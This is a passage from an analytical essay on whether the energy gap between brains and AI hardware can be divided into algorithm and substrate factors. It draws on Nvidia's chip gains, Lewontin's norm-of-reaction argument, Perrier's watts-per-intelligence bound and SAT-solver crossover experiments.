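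Slowing the clock comes closest to saving energy through hardware alone. A test chip that Dally describes runs at 0.46 to 1.05 volts and at 152 to 1,760 megahertz. Switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, so the chip should use about a fifth as much energy per switch at its lowest voltage as at its highest. If the lowest voltage goes with the slowest clock, the chip also runs at less than a tenth of its top speed. A user who can wait gets the saving without changing the program. Matching the top speed would take about twelve slow chips working together, which helps only if the program splits into parts that can run at the same time, as the brain's billions of slow neurons do.

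Noise is the clearest example of an energy saving that requires changes to both the algorithm and the hardware. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) lists four ideals that ordinary chips use energy to approximate: the same input always gives the same output, a component is unaffected by its own past, signals travel one way, and a shared clock keeps everything in step. A designer can save energy by lowering the voltage and letting some results become random, but an ordinary program will then make mistakes. A program that tolerates mistakes saves no energy unless the chip is also changed to allow them. Algorithms that draw random samples suit such hardware because they need randomness anyway.

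Aifer and colleagues define a new chip's energy advantage separately for each algorithm, as the energy the algorithm uses on the best digital hardware divided by the energy it uses on the new chip. A single substrate term would leave out how this ratio varies. It can be above 1 for one algorithm and below 1 for another, and it depends on how much of the algorithm the chip can run. If steps that account for 90% of the energy move to the new chip and the rest stay on the digital hardware, the total can fall by at most a factor of ten, however efficient the new chip is.

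### A thousandfold gain at Nvidia

Dally has published a breakdown of Nvidia's own progress, which shows how the test works on real chips. In his 2023 talk he said that the speed of a single GPU at running AI models had risen about a thousandfold in ten years, and divided the gain into four factors:

16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (smaller transistors) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

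Only the factor of 2.5 came from better transistors, even though Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre to a 5-nanometre manufacturing process over that decade, as Merritt notes in *Heeding Huang's Law*. Any program benefits from smaller transistors, but the factor of 16 required programs that still work with numbers stored in fewer bits, and the factor of 2 required networks with two zeros in every group of four weights.

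Complex instructions are harder to classify. Fetching and decoding an instruction, together with its data, takes about 30 picojoules on an older chip. If the instruction does a single multiply-add, which takes 1.5 picojoules, the overhead is twenty times the arithmetic. Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers and does 110 picojoules of arithmetic, which cuts the overhead to 22%. A neural network already made of matrix multiplications gets this saving with almost no changes, so it looks like a hardware gain, but a program that rarely multiplies matrices saves very little. Whether the saving counts as hardware or algorithm therefore depends on which program one starts with.

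A digital chip's instruction set is the list of commands it can carry out, and *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) describes it as the boundary between software and hardware. On Nvidia's older chips, multiplying two small matrices took a series of separate commands written into the program. On newer ones it takes a single command, and the chip handles the steps. This change moved the boundary, because steps that were part of the algorithm are now part of the substrate, even though the mathematics is the same.

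Although Dally's factors multiply neatly, they describe the path Nvidia took from one kind of program and chip to another, and don't show what each change would have saved on its own. They also measure gains in speed rather than energy efficiency. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the breakdown to a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years but puts the improvement in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, so the newest chip must draw about four times as much power as the oldest. Part of the extra speed came from doubling the area of silicon, which does not reduce the energy used per operation.

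### The case for separate levels

The opposite view is that the line is clear, because people can describe an algorithm completely without mentioning what runs it. The best-known version of this view is in the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 book *Vision*. Marr separated three levels of explanation for an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the representation and procedure it uses, and the physical machinery. A cash register, for example, adds prices. It can do this in decimal or binary, with either gears or transistors. Someone who knows only how the transistors work might never realise that the machine is adding prices.

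Philosophers make a related argument from multiple realisability, the idea that different materials can produce the same mental state or perform the same function. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (Chirimuuta, 2026) quotes John Haugeland, who held that the same formal system can exist in any number of media with no formally significant difference. Chess, for example, is the same game whether the pieces are wood, ivory or light on a screen. Computer science adds the mathematical result that a universal computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that another computer can run.

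These arguments show that the answer can stay the same when the material changes, but not that the energy does. Their defenders usually accepted that hardware matters in some ways. Marr accepted that the choice of procedure might depend on it. Herbert Simon wrote that almost nothing interesting about a working computer depends on its hardware, but he made an exception for speed. Energy should be an exception too. As Chirimuuta points out, nobody could build one of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word, even though Word is only a program.

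Aifer and colleagues give the example of a NOT gate, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The gate performs one binary operation per tick of the clock. Simulating the changing voltages inside it can take millions of FLOP, and simulating its transistors in microscopic detail can take billions or trillions. All three descriptions are of the same physical event, so how much computing the gate appears to do depends on which description is used.

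We treat a logic gate as performing one operation because its designers built it to do that. Nobody designed the brain to follow a particular procedure, so researchers have to choose the level at which to describe it. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, goes further and argues that which procedure any physical system carries out always depends on how an observer interprets it. Even without that claim, counts of the brain's operations vary widely with the level of description.

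Chirimuuta suggests asking whether another material could feasibly run the same procedure, rather than whether it could run it at all. She calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description of it could feasibly run in a fundamentally different material and accounts for everything the system is known to do. She argues that artificial neural networks are feasible to run but, as models of brain areas, don't account for everything those areas are known to do, because they leave out most of the chemistry. A molecule-by-molecule simulation might account for it all, but would take far too much computing to be feasible.

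### Arguments that brains have no such line

Some researchers conclude that the brain's algorithm and substrate cannot be separated at all. Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that all real information processing depends on energy, and that how a system obtains and uses energy depends on what it is made of. He concluded that information processing depends on the system's material, so substrate independence fails in important real cases. Chirimuuta cites his argument as a forerunner of her own.

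Both premises are true, but "depends" could mean that a calculation needs energy or that a different material would change its answer, and the first does not imply the second. A defender of separate levels can therefore accept the premises and still hold that the same computation could run on a different material, which is how the philosopher Zoe Drayson replies to similar arguments. Thagard's argument about practical limits is stronger. An animal that recognises a predator too late has not done the same job as one that recognises it in time, even if both reach the same answer. The weaker conclusion, about practical limits, is enough for the efficiency gap, because the formula concerns how much energy a computation takes, not whether it is possible.

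Chirimuuta herself argues from evolution that a brain's fine physical details matter to its function. An arm can signal one bit if it is only ever up or down, but many more if its exact angle carries meaning. The richer code uses particular properties of an arm, so it is harder to transfer to another object. On her account, if a brain's fine details made no difference, it would be leaving most of its signalling capacity unused, and animals short of food could not sustain that waste. But scarcity does not show that brains use all of that capacity, because a noisy organ may need to ignore many of its own details to work reliably, and evolution does not remove every inefficiency. Chirimuuta also cites a very simplified model of the cortex that performed surprisingly well against a more detailed one, and leaves open how much detail matters.

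Geoffrey Hinton's 2022 idea of "mortal computation" concerns machines that engineers could build. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that hardware saves energy by using its natural physics to compute instead of imitating the computation digitally. Manufacturing leaves small differences between analog devices, so each chip has to learn its own settings. Those settings are useless on any other chip, so what the machine has learned is lost when it fails, whereas a digital program can be copied to a new machine.

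An early version of Mead's retina chip produced a random pattern under even light because no two of its transistors were the same. A later version used ultraviolet light to adjust the charge stored at each point until the outputs evened out. Because these charges corrected for the differences among one chip's transistors, they would have been wrong for any other chip.

This is good evidence that learned settings can be inseparable from a device, but the procedure that produced them is still separable. Every retina chip adjusted its charges by the same rule, and that rule doesn't refer to any particular chip. Engineers could also train a second chip to imitate the outputs of the first, which would copy its behaviour, though not necessarily its settings. The review's first step, that efficiency gains at the hardware level require the natural physics of the device, is also too strong, because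 Nvidia's 1,250-fold improvement came from digital chips.

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru make the broadest claim, which they call biological computationalism. Their subject is consciousness, but their premises also concern energy. According to Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism*, they hold that brains combine discrete events with continuous quantities because they are made of a fluid material. They also hold that processing at one scale, such as molecules, cannot be separated from processing at another, such as networks, and that brains evolved this arrangement to save energy. If they are right, the brain has no algorithm in the sense the formula needs, because any description that omits the material also omits part of the computation.

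Each premise is open to challenge. A digital computer can approximate continuous quantities to any stated precision, though this may use a lot of energy, and noise in a brain limits how much precision matters. Experiments can partly test the claim about scales. Lynn successfully predicted neurons' activity from simple weighted sums, which suggests that a description without molecules can capture a great deal, at least at the timescale of those recordings. And a procedure that evolved to save energy in one material may still work in another, just as *Word* was written for particular computers and now runs on many.

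Milinkovic and Aru do not insist on living tissue. Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation* explains that they care whether a system performs the right kind of computation, and that new substrates might do so. That concession brings back some of the separation between algorithm and substrate that they reject. If two different materials can perform the same kind of computation, people can describe that computation without naming either material. The remaining claim is that a conventional digital chip may need an especially large amount of energy to run a brain's procedure.

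### The hardware lottery

Even on ordinary computers, where software and hardware are clearly separate, the choice of algorithm depends on the chips available. Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her examples include neural networks, which were out of favour for decades before suitable hardware arrived.

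Mead's 2022 article describes AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky spent months fitting it to two graphics cards made for video games. Training took six days and would have taken weeks or months without that work. AlexNet's success led other researchers to build bigger networks of the same kind, and companies then designed chips for them. Google's tensor processing unit places its multipliers side by side so that data move only to the nearest neighbour. Google reported that the chip did 30 to 80 times as many operations per joule as other processors of its generation. Hooker is concerned about specialised hardware partly because moving away from an established combination of chip and algorithm becomes more expensive as the two adapt to each other.

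*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* applies the idea to backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, which passes an error back through the layers to work out how much each weight contributed to it. Backpropagation relies on large matrix multiplications and on storing each layer's results, both of which suit today's chips. Learning rules closer to the brain's, which update each connection from local information, tend to use the same chips poorly. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes hardware that would favor local rules instead. If each layer sat on its own chip, backpropagation would make the first chip wait for results from the last, while a local rule would let all the chips learn at once and fetch less data from far away.

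The number of operations in today's programs partly reflects how much energy each kind of operation uses on today's chips. In a hypothetical example, one program for a task needs 10^14 operations in dense matrices, and a GPU uses 10^-12 joules for each. Another program needs only 10^13 operations, but they are irregular, and the GPU uses 5 × 10^-11 joules for each. The first program uses 100 joules and the second 500, so a programmer trying to save energy would choose the first, even though it performs ten times as many operations. This doesn't prove that a better algorithm exists for some other chip, because dense matrix multiplication might turn out to be a good choice on any hardware.

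If a brain needs 10^12 operations for the same task, the algorithmic term is 100 for the program in use and 10 for the one the programmer rejected. Under the formula, the extra factor of ten counts as wasteful software. But on a chip that could perform irregular operations at 10^-12 joules each, the rejected program would use 10 joules, and the programmer would switch to it.

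## When a joint effect can be divided

To say how much of the gap comes from the algorithm, we need to know how much energy a task would take if the algorithm changed and the substrate stayed the same. We can't get this from the two-term formula, because it compares a brain with a computer, which differ in both algorithm and substrate. We would need two more systems, one running the brain's algorithm on silicon and one running an AI's algorithm on neurons.

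Let L(a, h) be the base-10 logarithm of the energy per task, in joules, when algorithm a runs on substrate h. A task that takes 100 joules has L = 2, and adding 1 to L multiplies the energy by ten. Two algorithms and two substrates make four cells:

| | On neurons | On silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's algorithm | L(brain, neurons): a living brain | L(brain, silicon): no full example exists |
| AI's algorithm | L(AI, neurons): no full example exists | L(AI, silicon): a computer running AI |

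The efficiency gap, in orders of magnitude, is L(AI, silicon) − L(brain, neurons). Researchers can observe only those two cells and must estimate the others.

Every entry in the table is an energy, so if we could fill in all four cells, we wouldn't need to count a brain's operations or decide how many FLOP a synaptic event is worth. We would still need to decide where the algorithm ends and the hardware begins, because anyone moving the brain's procedure to silicon has to choose which of its details to carry over.

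### Separable gaps and interactions

A product formula is harmless when L(a, h) is the sum of one number for the algorithm and another for the substrate:

L(a, h) = A(a) + H(h)

Moving from neurons to silicon then adds H(silicon) − H(neurons) whichever algorithm runs, and replacing the brain's algorithm with the AI's adds A(AI) − A(brain) on either substrate. In joules, each change multiplies the energy by its own fixed factor. A gap like this is separable, and people hope to learn these two factors from the algorithmic and substrate terms. The terms equal the factors if each algorithm needs the same number of operations on both substrates and each substrate uses the same energy per operation for both algorithms.

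The interaction is the amount by which the four cells depart from a sum:

interaction = L(AI, silicon) + L(brain, neurons) − L(brain, silicon) − L(AI, neurons)

The interaction is zero for a separable gap, because each A and each H is added once and subtracted once. If the interaction is negative, the logarithms for the two existing pairs add up to less than those for the two crossed pairs. This would happen if each algorithm suited its own substrate.

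Dally's figures for fetching and multiplying numbers allow the same calculation inside a computer. Rearranging the program alone cut the energy 27-fold, and moving the memory alone cut it 74-fold. Doing both cut it 167-fold, rather than the 2,000-fold expected from multiplying the two savings. The interaction is therefore a factor of 12, or about +1.1 orders of magnitude, and is positive because the two changes remove some of the same waste. The programmer gets credit for a factor of 27 by acting before the chip designer, but for little more than a factor of 2 by acting after. The credit a factor receives therefore depends on whether it is swapped first or second, which is called order dependence.

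### An invented case

In Dally's example both changes save energy in either order, so people would disagree only about how much each one saved. The disagreement can be much worse. Here are four invented values of L:

| | On neurons | On silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's algorithm | 2 | 8 |
| AI's algorithm | 9 | 5 |

The brain uses 100 joules for the task and the computer uses 100,000, so the gap is 3 orders of magnitude. Getting from the brain to the computer means changing both the substrate and the algorithm, in one order or the other:

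| Order of the swaps | Credit to the substrate | Credit to the algorithm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate first | 8 − 2 = +6 | 5 − 8 = −3 | +3 |
| Algorithm first | 5 − 9 = −4 | 9 − 2 = +7 | +3 |

If we swap the substrate first, moving from neurons to silicon multiplies energy use by a million, and switching to the AI's algorithm then cuts it by a factor of a thousand. This suggests that the hardware is inefficient and the software is excellent. If we swap the algorithm first, energy use rises by a factor of ten million, and moving to silicon then cuts it by a factor of 10,000, which suggests the opposite. Both calculations use the same four numbers, and both are correct.

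Each factor's two credits differ by 10, the size of the interaction (5 + 2 − 8 − 9 = −10). Averaging the two orders would give the substrate +1 and the algorithm +2, but no single swap in the table has either effect.

Measuring the brain and the computer more precisely would not reveal the problem. The next table keeps their values at 2 and 5 and changes only the two cells that nobody can observe. Where a factor has two credits, the first listed is the credit it gets when it is swapped before the other factor.

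| Brain's algorithm on silicon | AI's algorithm on neurons | Interaction | Credit to the substrate | Credit to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 | +2 or +1.5 | +1.5 or +1 |
| 8 | 9 | −10 | +6 or −4 | +7 or −3 |

An interaction of half an order of magnitude leaves each credit uncertain by a factor of about three, which is probably tolerable for someone planning a research budget. A factor's credit changes sign only when the interaction reduces it by more than the credit the factor gets when counted first.

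### Is a reversal likely?

Selection gives a general reason to expect a negative interaction between algorithms and substrates. Suppose the brain's algorithm uses less energy on neurons than the AI's would, because evolution selected it there, and the AI's algorithm uses less energy on silicon than the brain's would, because programmers selected it there. In symbols, L(brain, neurons) < L(AI, neurons) and L(AI, silicon) < L(brain, silicon). Adding these inequalities shows that the interaction is negative. Replacing the brain's algorithm with the AI's would then raise the energy on neurons and lower it on silicon, so the sign of the algorithm's credit would depend on whether the algorithm or the substrate is replaced first. The sign of the substrate's credit might also depend on the order, but it doesn't have to.

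That supposition could be wrong. No language model was ever tested on neurons during evolution, programmers have never had the brain's algorithm to test on silicon, and neither process selected for low energy use alone. People who expect large savings from copying the brain's methods in software are assuming that L(brain, silicon) is lower than L(AI, silicon). If they are right, and the brain's algorithm is also the better one on neurons, the algorithm's credit is positive whether the algorithm or the hardware is changed first.

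The invented case shows a pattern that geneticists call reciprocal sign epistasis. As *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* explains, this occurs when two mutations are each harmful alone but beneficial together. Starting from the AI's algorithm on silicon, changing only the algorithm raises the energy a thousandfold and changing only the substrate raises it ten-thousandfold, but changing both cuts it a thousandfold. An engineer who made one change at a time and kept only the improvements would never reach the brain's combination of algorithm and substrate.

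Engineers have more than two algorithms and two substrates to choose from, so a series of small improvements might lead around the obstacle. Similarly, in biology, a fitness landscape can have several peaks only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis somewhere, but such epistasis does not guarantee several peaks. *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions* (Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova, 2022) starts from an earlier proof of this result.

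Chip design has milder cases. In *Learning to Formulate*, Ding and Shang (2026) simulated a graphics processor. They found that splitting matrices into 64-by-64 blocks was slower on the original chip, but was part of the best design when the registers, cache and matrix hardware also changed. They measured speed, not energy.

### Perrier's bound

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) derives a lower limit on the power a system needs for a given amount of intelligence. The limit looks like a law of physics and multiplies a factor for hardware by one for the algorithm, so it seems to offer a principled way to divide the gap.

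The derivation is short. Let N be the minimum number of irreversible bit operations that a task needs, and c the Landauer limit, kT ln 2. Real machines use more energy than the limit, by an overhead factor F:

E = F × N × c

Perrier defines intelligence, I, as a weighted score on a set of tasks, and assumes that it is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations:

I ≤ αN

The constant α is the algorithmic yield, the most intelligence that a system gets from each irreversible operation. Watts per intelligence, Φ, is the power divided by I, and the power is the energy divided by the running time τ. Substituting for E and I makes N cancel:

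Φ = FNc / (τI) ≥ cF / (ατ)

Perrier concludes that efficiency gains come either from reducing the hardware overhead F or from raising the algorithmic yield α. The logarithm of the limit is log F − log α plus terms for temperature and time. If F depended only on the hardware and α only on the algorithm, their contributions to the limit would be separable.

The derivation requires neither condition. It works for any single system, using that system's own F and α. Perrier assumes independence only when interpreting the result, by treating F and α as two separate things to improve. An engineer can rely on that interpretation only if lowering F leaves α unchanged.

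The paper's definitions give reasons to doubt this. Perrier first treats F as a property of the algorithm and later as a property of the whole system. F includes the energy used to move data and control program flow, and both depend on what the program does. In one example, the same image-recognition network runs on an ordinary processor, a GPU and a neuromorphic chip, and F is lowest on the neuromorphic chip because that chip updates only the active units. Because the example uses only one algorithm, it can't show whether the ranking would hold for another, such as a network whose units are all active.

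The yield, α, has a similar problem. Perrier calls it a constant but also writes that intelligence depends on both the algorithm and the hardware, since a slower processor finishes fewer tasks in a given time and scores lower. With the same algorithm, the slower machine therefore produces less intelligence from the same minimum number of operations. We could avoid this by choosing one α large enough for the inequality to hold for every system, but α would then be the same for all algorithms, and nobody could improve efficiency by raising it.

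F might also depend on the pair for a physical reason. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) describes research by Wolpert, Kolchinsky and others on "mismatch cost", the extra energy a device wastes when its mix of inputs differs from the mix on which it wastes least. The device's physics determines the ideal mix, and the program helps determine the actual mix, so the extra waste depends on both. The researchers proved lower bounds on this waste, but these don't establish how much of a real chip's energy use it explains.

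*Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) changes the notation so that F depends only on the substrate, with a value of about a billion for present-day transistors. A single value per substrate is hard to reconcile with the GPU that uses far more energy per operation when generating a reply than when reading a prompt. The number of operations, N, still depends on the whole system, so it can also include an interaction between algorithm and hardware. Perrier writes that the information behind a saving in operations may lie in the program or the trained weights, but also in the circuit layout or the organisation of the memory. A change of hardware can therefore reduce N, even though N looks like the algorithm's contribution.

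Perrier compares two systems by assuming that both have the same overhead, so that halving the operations halves the energy. This isolates the effect of doing fewer operations, but it leaves out cases like the irregular program on a GPU, which needed a tenth of the operations but used fifty times as much energy for each. Perrier also proves that savings multiply when one improvement follows another. The proof compares each system with the one just before it, so it covers the improvements in only one order and would hold however they interacted.

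### The same split in watts and in joules

Researchers also divide measured gains this way. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested language models small enough to run on a personal computer and divided each model's accuracy by the power its chip drew. They report that this ratio rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with a factor of 3.1 from better models and 1.7 from better hardware. Accuracy divided by energy rose 18-fold, with the same factor of 3.1 from models but 5.9 from hardware.

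On a logarithmic scale, models account for 68% of the gain per watt and 39% of the gain per joule. Hardware's share is larger per joule because newer chips also generate answers faster, which saves energy even when they draw the same power. The efficiency gap concerns energy per task, so the per-joule figure is the relevant one.

The share of queries on which a local model at least equalled a frontier model rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, which matches the factor of 3.1. But as Saad-Falcon and colleagues define power and response time, both can vary with the model as well as the chip. The hardware factor would be the same for every model only if a new chip cut each model's energy by the same proportion.

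### Bricks, mortar and genes

Biologists have faced the same difficulty in the debate about nature and nurture. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we cannot tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to say how many inches of a person's height come from genes and how many from environment.

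Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by dividing up variation instead. The analysis of variance splits the difference between an individual and the population average into parts for genes, environment, their interaction and a random remainder. Lewontin calls this equation "completely tautological", because the definitions of the last two parts make it balance. The two-term formula for energy also balances by definition, whether or not its terms match the effects of changing anything.

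The results also depend on which population the geneticist studies. If everyone lives in a similar environment, genes will account for most of the variation, even if a new environment would change the trait completely. An inherited metabolic disease can have a heritability of 1, meaning that genes account for all the variation in the population, and still be curable. Likewise, an analysis that attributed 90% of the energy gap to software would not show that a new chip could save only the remaining 10%.

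Lewontin preferred to study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the trait for each combination of genotype and environment. The four-cell table of L(a, h) is a small norm of reaction for energy. Measured norms of reaction often show strong interactions. In fruit fly data that Lewontin cited, most genotypes' survival rates varied across three temperatures, and the genotype that did better at one temperature often did worse at another.

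He recognised one exception. If the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, their effects add, and the analysis of variance does show what each factor does. This is the same condition as separability, with height in place of the logarithm of energy. He also described how people come to assume additivity without evidence. Some consider it the simplest hypothesis or a good first approximation, and some adopt it because it suits a conclusion they already hold. Others measure a small interaction over a narrow range of conditions and extend the result to a wide one. This last mistake would be easy to make with computers. If two programs keep the same energy ratio on several similar GPUs, that is very little evidence of what the ratio would be on neurons.

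### Sober and Northcott on apportioning credit

The philosopher Elliott Sober took up this question in a 1988 article on apportioning causal responsibility, which Northcott (2006) discusses at length in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*. Sober contrasted a particle acted on by gravity and electricity with a corn plant growing from its genes in fertilised soil. Each force adds the same acceleration to the particle whether or not the other is present, so we can say how much each contributes. The corn plant would not grow at all if it lacked either genes or an environment, so neither adds a separate amount of height. Sober still thought that biologists could compare the two across a population, and concluded that different sciences understand causal responsibility differently.

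Northcott disagrees with that conclusion and proposes one definition for both sciences. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, gives it in a compact form:

strength of C = E(C1 & W) − E(C0 & W)

Here E is the size of the effect, C1 is the cause as it is, C0 is the alternative we compare it with, and W is the background we hold fixed. A cause has a definite strength only once we have chosen the alternative and the background. The background can matter a great deal for the plant, but it makes no difference for the particle, because the accelerations add.

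Northcott illustrates this with a farmer whose old greenhouse and old strain of plant yield 4 units. A new greenhouse alone would raise the yield to 6 and a new strain alone would raise it to 8, but the two together would lower it to 2. A farmer who can afford only one improvement should buy the new strain, which adds 4 units, while the greenhouse adds 2. Yet an analysis of variance suggests that the strain has no effect, because the average yield is 5 with either strain, and that the greenhouse does, because the average is 6 with the old one and 4 with the new one. This is misleading because the averages include the yield with both improvements, which the farmer can't afford.

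Northcott's definition, applied to the invented energies, gives the substrate a strength of +6 when the background is the brain's algorithm and −4 when it is the AI's, the same credits as before. The definition gives no reason to prefer either credit, but it makes clear that they are answers to different questions, and each can be calculated from only two of the four cells. A company that wants to know how much energy its present software would use on a different substrate can ignore the brain's algorithm.

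### From height to the logarithm of energy

Whether the effects of algorithm and hardware add can depend on the scale. Suppose the brain's algorithm uses 1 joule on neurons and 10 on silicon, while the AI's uses 100 on neurons and 1,000 on silicon. Moving to silicon adds 9 joules for the brain's algorithm and 900 for the AI's, so the effects do not add in joules. But both moves multiply energy use by ten, so the effects add in logarithms. Logarithms suit the efficiency gap because it is a ratio, and a more efficient chip tends to cut energy by a factor rather than by a fixed number of joules.

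Some energy totals can be divided exactly. The chips, host machines and idle capacity behind a Gemini prompt each use some number of joules, and these add up like the bricks in Lewontin's wall. But this divides the energy by machine, not between algorithm and hardware, and a different program would change several of the amounts at once.

A reversal does not depend on the scale used to measure energy. Dorigo, Vischia and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Co-Design of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* that a common mathematical test for coupling between hardware and software can give a different answer when someone rescales the quantity being minimised. In the invented case, though, the brain's algorithm uses less energy on neurons and the AI's uses less on silicon, whether energy is measured in joules, in logarithms, or on any other scale where more energy means a higher number.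 The effects of algorithm and substrate cannot add on any such scale, because then the same substrate would use less energy for both algorithms.

Alternatives are easier to choose for energy than for genes. Northcott notes that if we compare a corn plant's genes with no genes, and its environment with one where nothing grows, each gets full credit for the plant's 145 centimetres. We can't do this with the energy gap, because a computer without an algorithm doesn't perform the task at all. But the alternatives are already part of the question, which is about replacing the AI's algorithm with the brain's and silicon with neurons. We only have to choose which algorithm to hold fixed while we change the substrate, and which substrate to hold fixed while we change the algorithm.

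The energy gap is harder to divide than the effects of genes and environment in two other respects. Genes and environments occur in many combinations, which gives geneticists some variation to analyse, whereas the brain's algorithm and the AI's each come with their own substrate, as if every plant of one strain grew in one field and every plant of the other strain in another. Also, a seed and its soil are separate objects, but an algorithm is a description of what its substrate does, and people can move the line between algorithm and substrate, as Nvidia did when it turned a series of commands into one.

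Computers have an advantage over people as experimental subjects. Lewontin pointed out that nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because the same genotype can't grow up in several environments. But researchers can grow clones of a plant under different conditions, and they can similarly run copies of a program on several chips.

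## What crossover experiments in computing show

A crossover experiment runs old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware. These runs and the two ordinary pairings, old with old and new with new, fill all four cells of the table, which lets researchers calculate the interaction from measurements. Researchers have run full or partial crossover experiments on logic problems, chess and language models.

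### Two decades of SAT solvers

The most complete case concerns Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is a logical formula, and a solver has to find out whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes the whole formula true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They ran all six on a 1999 PC with a 467-megahertz Pentium III and on a 2019 server with a 2.6-gigahertz Xeon. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved:

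| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

The new machine alone adds 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone add 41, but the two together add 138. About half of the gain therefore needs both changes. Hardware accounts for 20% of the gain if we change it first and 70% if we change it second.

Fichte and colleagues found that new solvers on the old machine solved 94 problems and old solvers on the new machine solved 80, and concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. The ranking is the same from either starting point. Starting from the old pair, new solvers add more than a new machine does. Starting from the new pair, going back to the old solvers loses more problems (111) than going back to the old machine (97). But the margin is small. If we count every problem solved by at least one of a group's three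 solvers, the two mixed pairs tie at 124, compared with 87 for the old pair and 198 for the new one. The experiment therefore gives a fairly stable ranking of the two changes, but no stable percentage for how much each contributed.

### Three scales for the same four numbers

The interaction looks much smaller if we compare ratios. The new machine multiplies the old solvers' score by 1.5 and the new solvers' score by 2.0. If the hardware and solver effects simply multiplied, the new solvers on the new machine would have solved about 142 problems. They solved 191, so the interaction accounts for a factor of only 1.3. Hardware's share of the logarithmic gain is then 32% measured with the old solvers or 55% with the new ones, a much narrower range than 20% to 70%.

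But the test had only 200 problems, and the new solvers on the new machine failed on just nine, so a larger gain was almost impossible to detect. One way to allow for this ceiling is to compare odds, the number of problems solved divided by the number unsolved. Moving from the old machine to the new one raises the old solvers' odds from 0.36 to 0.67 and the new solvers' odds from 0.88 to 21.

| Scale | New machine's effect on old solvers | New machine's effect on new solvers | Interaction |
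|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | +27 | +97 | +70 |
| Ratio of problems solved | ×1.5 | ×2.0 | ×1.3 |
| Ratio of odds | ×1.9 | ×24 | ×13 |

To measure the efficiency gap, we want to compare the time or energy that each pair needs for the same problem, which none of these scales does. The experiment provides only part of that comparison, because a run that hits the 900-second limit shows only that the solver needed longer. If every doubling of speed let a solver finish the same number of extra problems, the plain count would grow linearly with the logarithm of speed, and the leftover 70 would be a better guide than the leftover 1.3.

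Fichte and colleagues rejected newer competition problems, partly because many were too large for the old machine. Including them would probably have made the interaction bigger, since the old machine would have failed on them with any solver. The memory limit probably also made the interaction smaller, because it stopped the 2019 server from using most of its 128 gigabytes.

Some of the individual results don't depend on the scale at all:

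| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Siege solves 36 fewer problems than Grasp on the old machine but 17 more on the new one. MapleSat19 solves 29 fewer than Glucose on the old machine and 7 more on the new one, though a gain of 7 so close to the ceiling is weak evidence. In both pairs, the better program depends on the machine, as in the invented case of the brain and the computer, even though both machines here have Intel processors and run the same programs. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for MapleSat19's poor result on the old machine. They suspected its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for modern hardware.

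### Chess engines and bigger computers

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) divides progress in chess into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. To measure the third part, which is an interaction between software and hardware, Christiano proposes two matches. One would find how little computing power a new engine needs to beat an old engine running on old hardware. The other would find how much computing power the old engine needs to beat the new engine running on new hardware.

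In his hypothetical example, the new engine might win with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware. Better software would then be worth a factor of 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new one. The factor of 100 between these two figures would come from adaptation.

For the match on old hardware, Christiano wanted the modern engine that runs best on very small computers. This is a re-optimised port, in which programmers redesign an algorithm to suit another machine. Fichte and colleagues wanted something closer to a literal port, which moves the algorithm across unchanged. They decided against an open contest because developers would tune modern solvers for old machines, and Fichte and colleagues thought this would distort the comparison. A re-optimised port shows what programmers could do with an old machine using today's knowledge,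 while a literal port shows how today's programs would perform on it.

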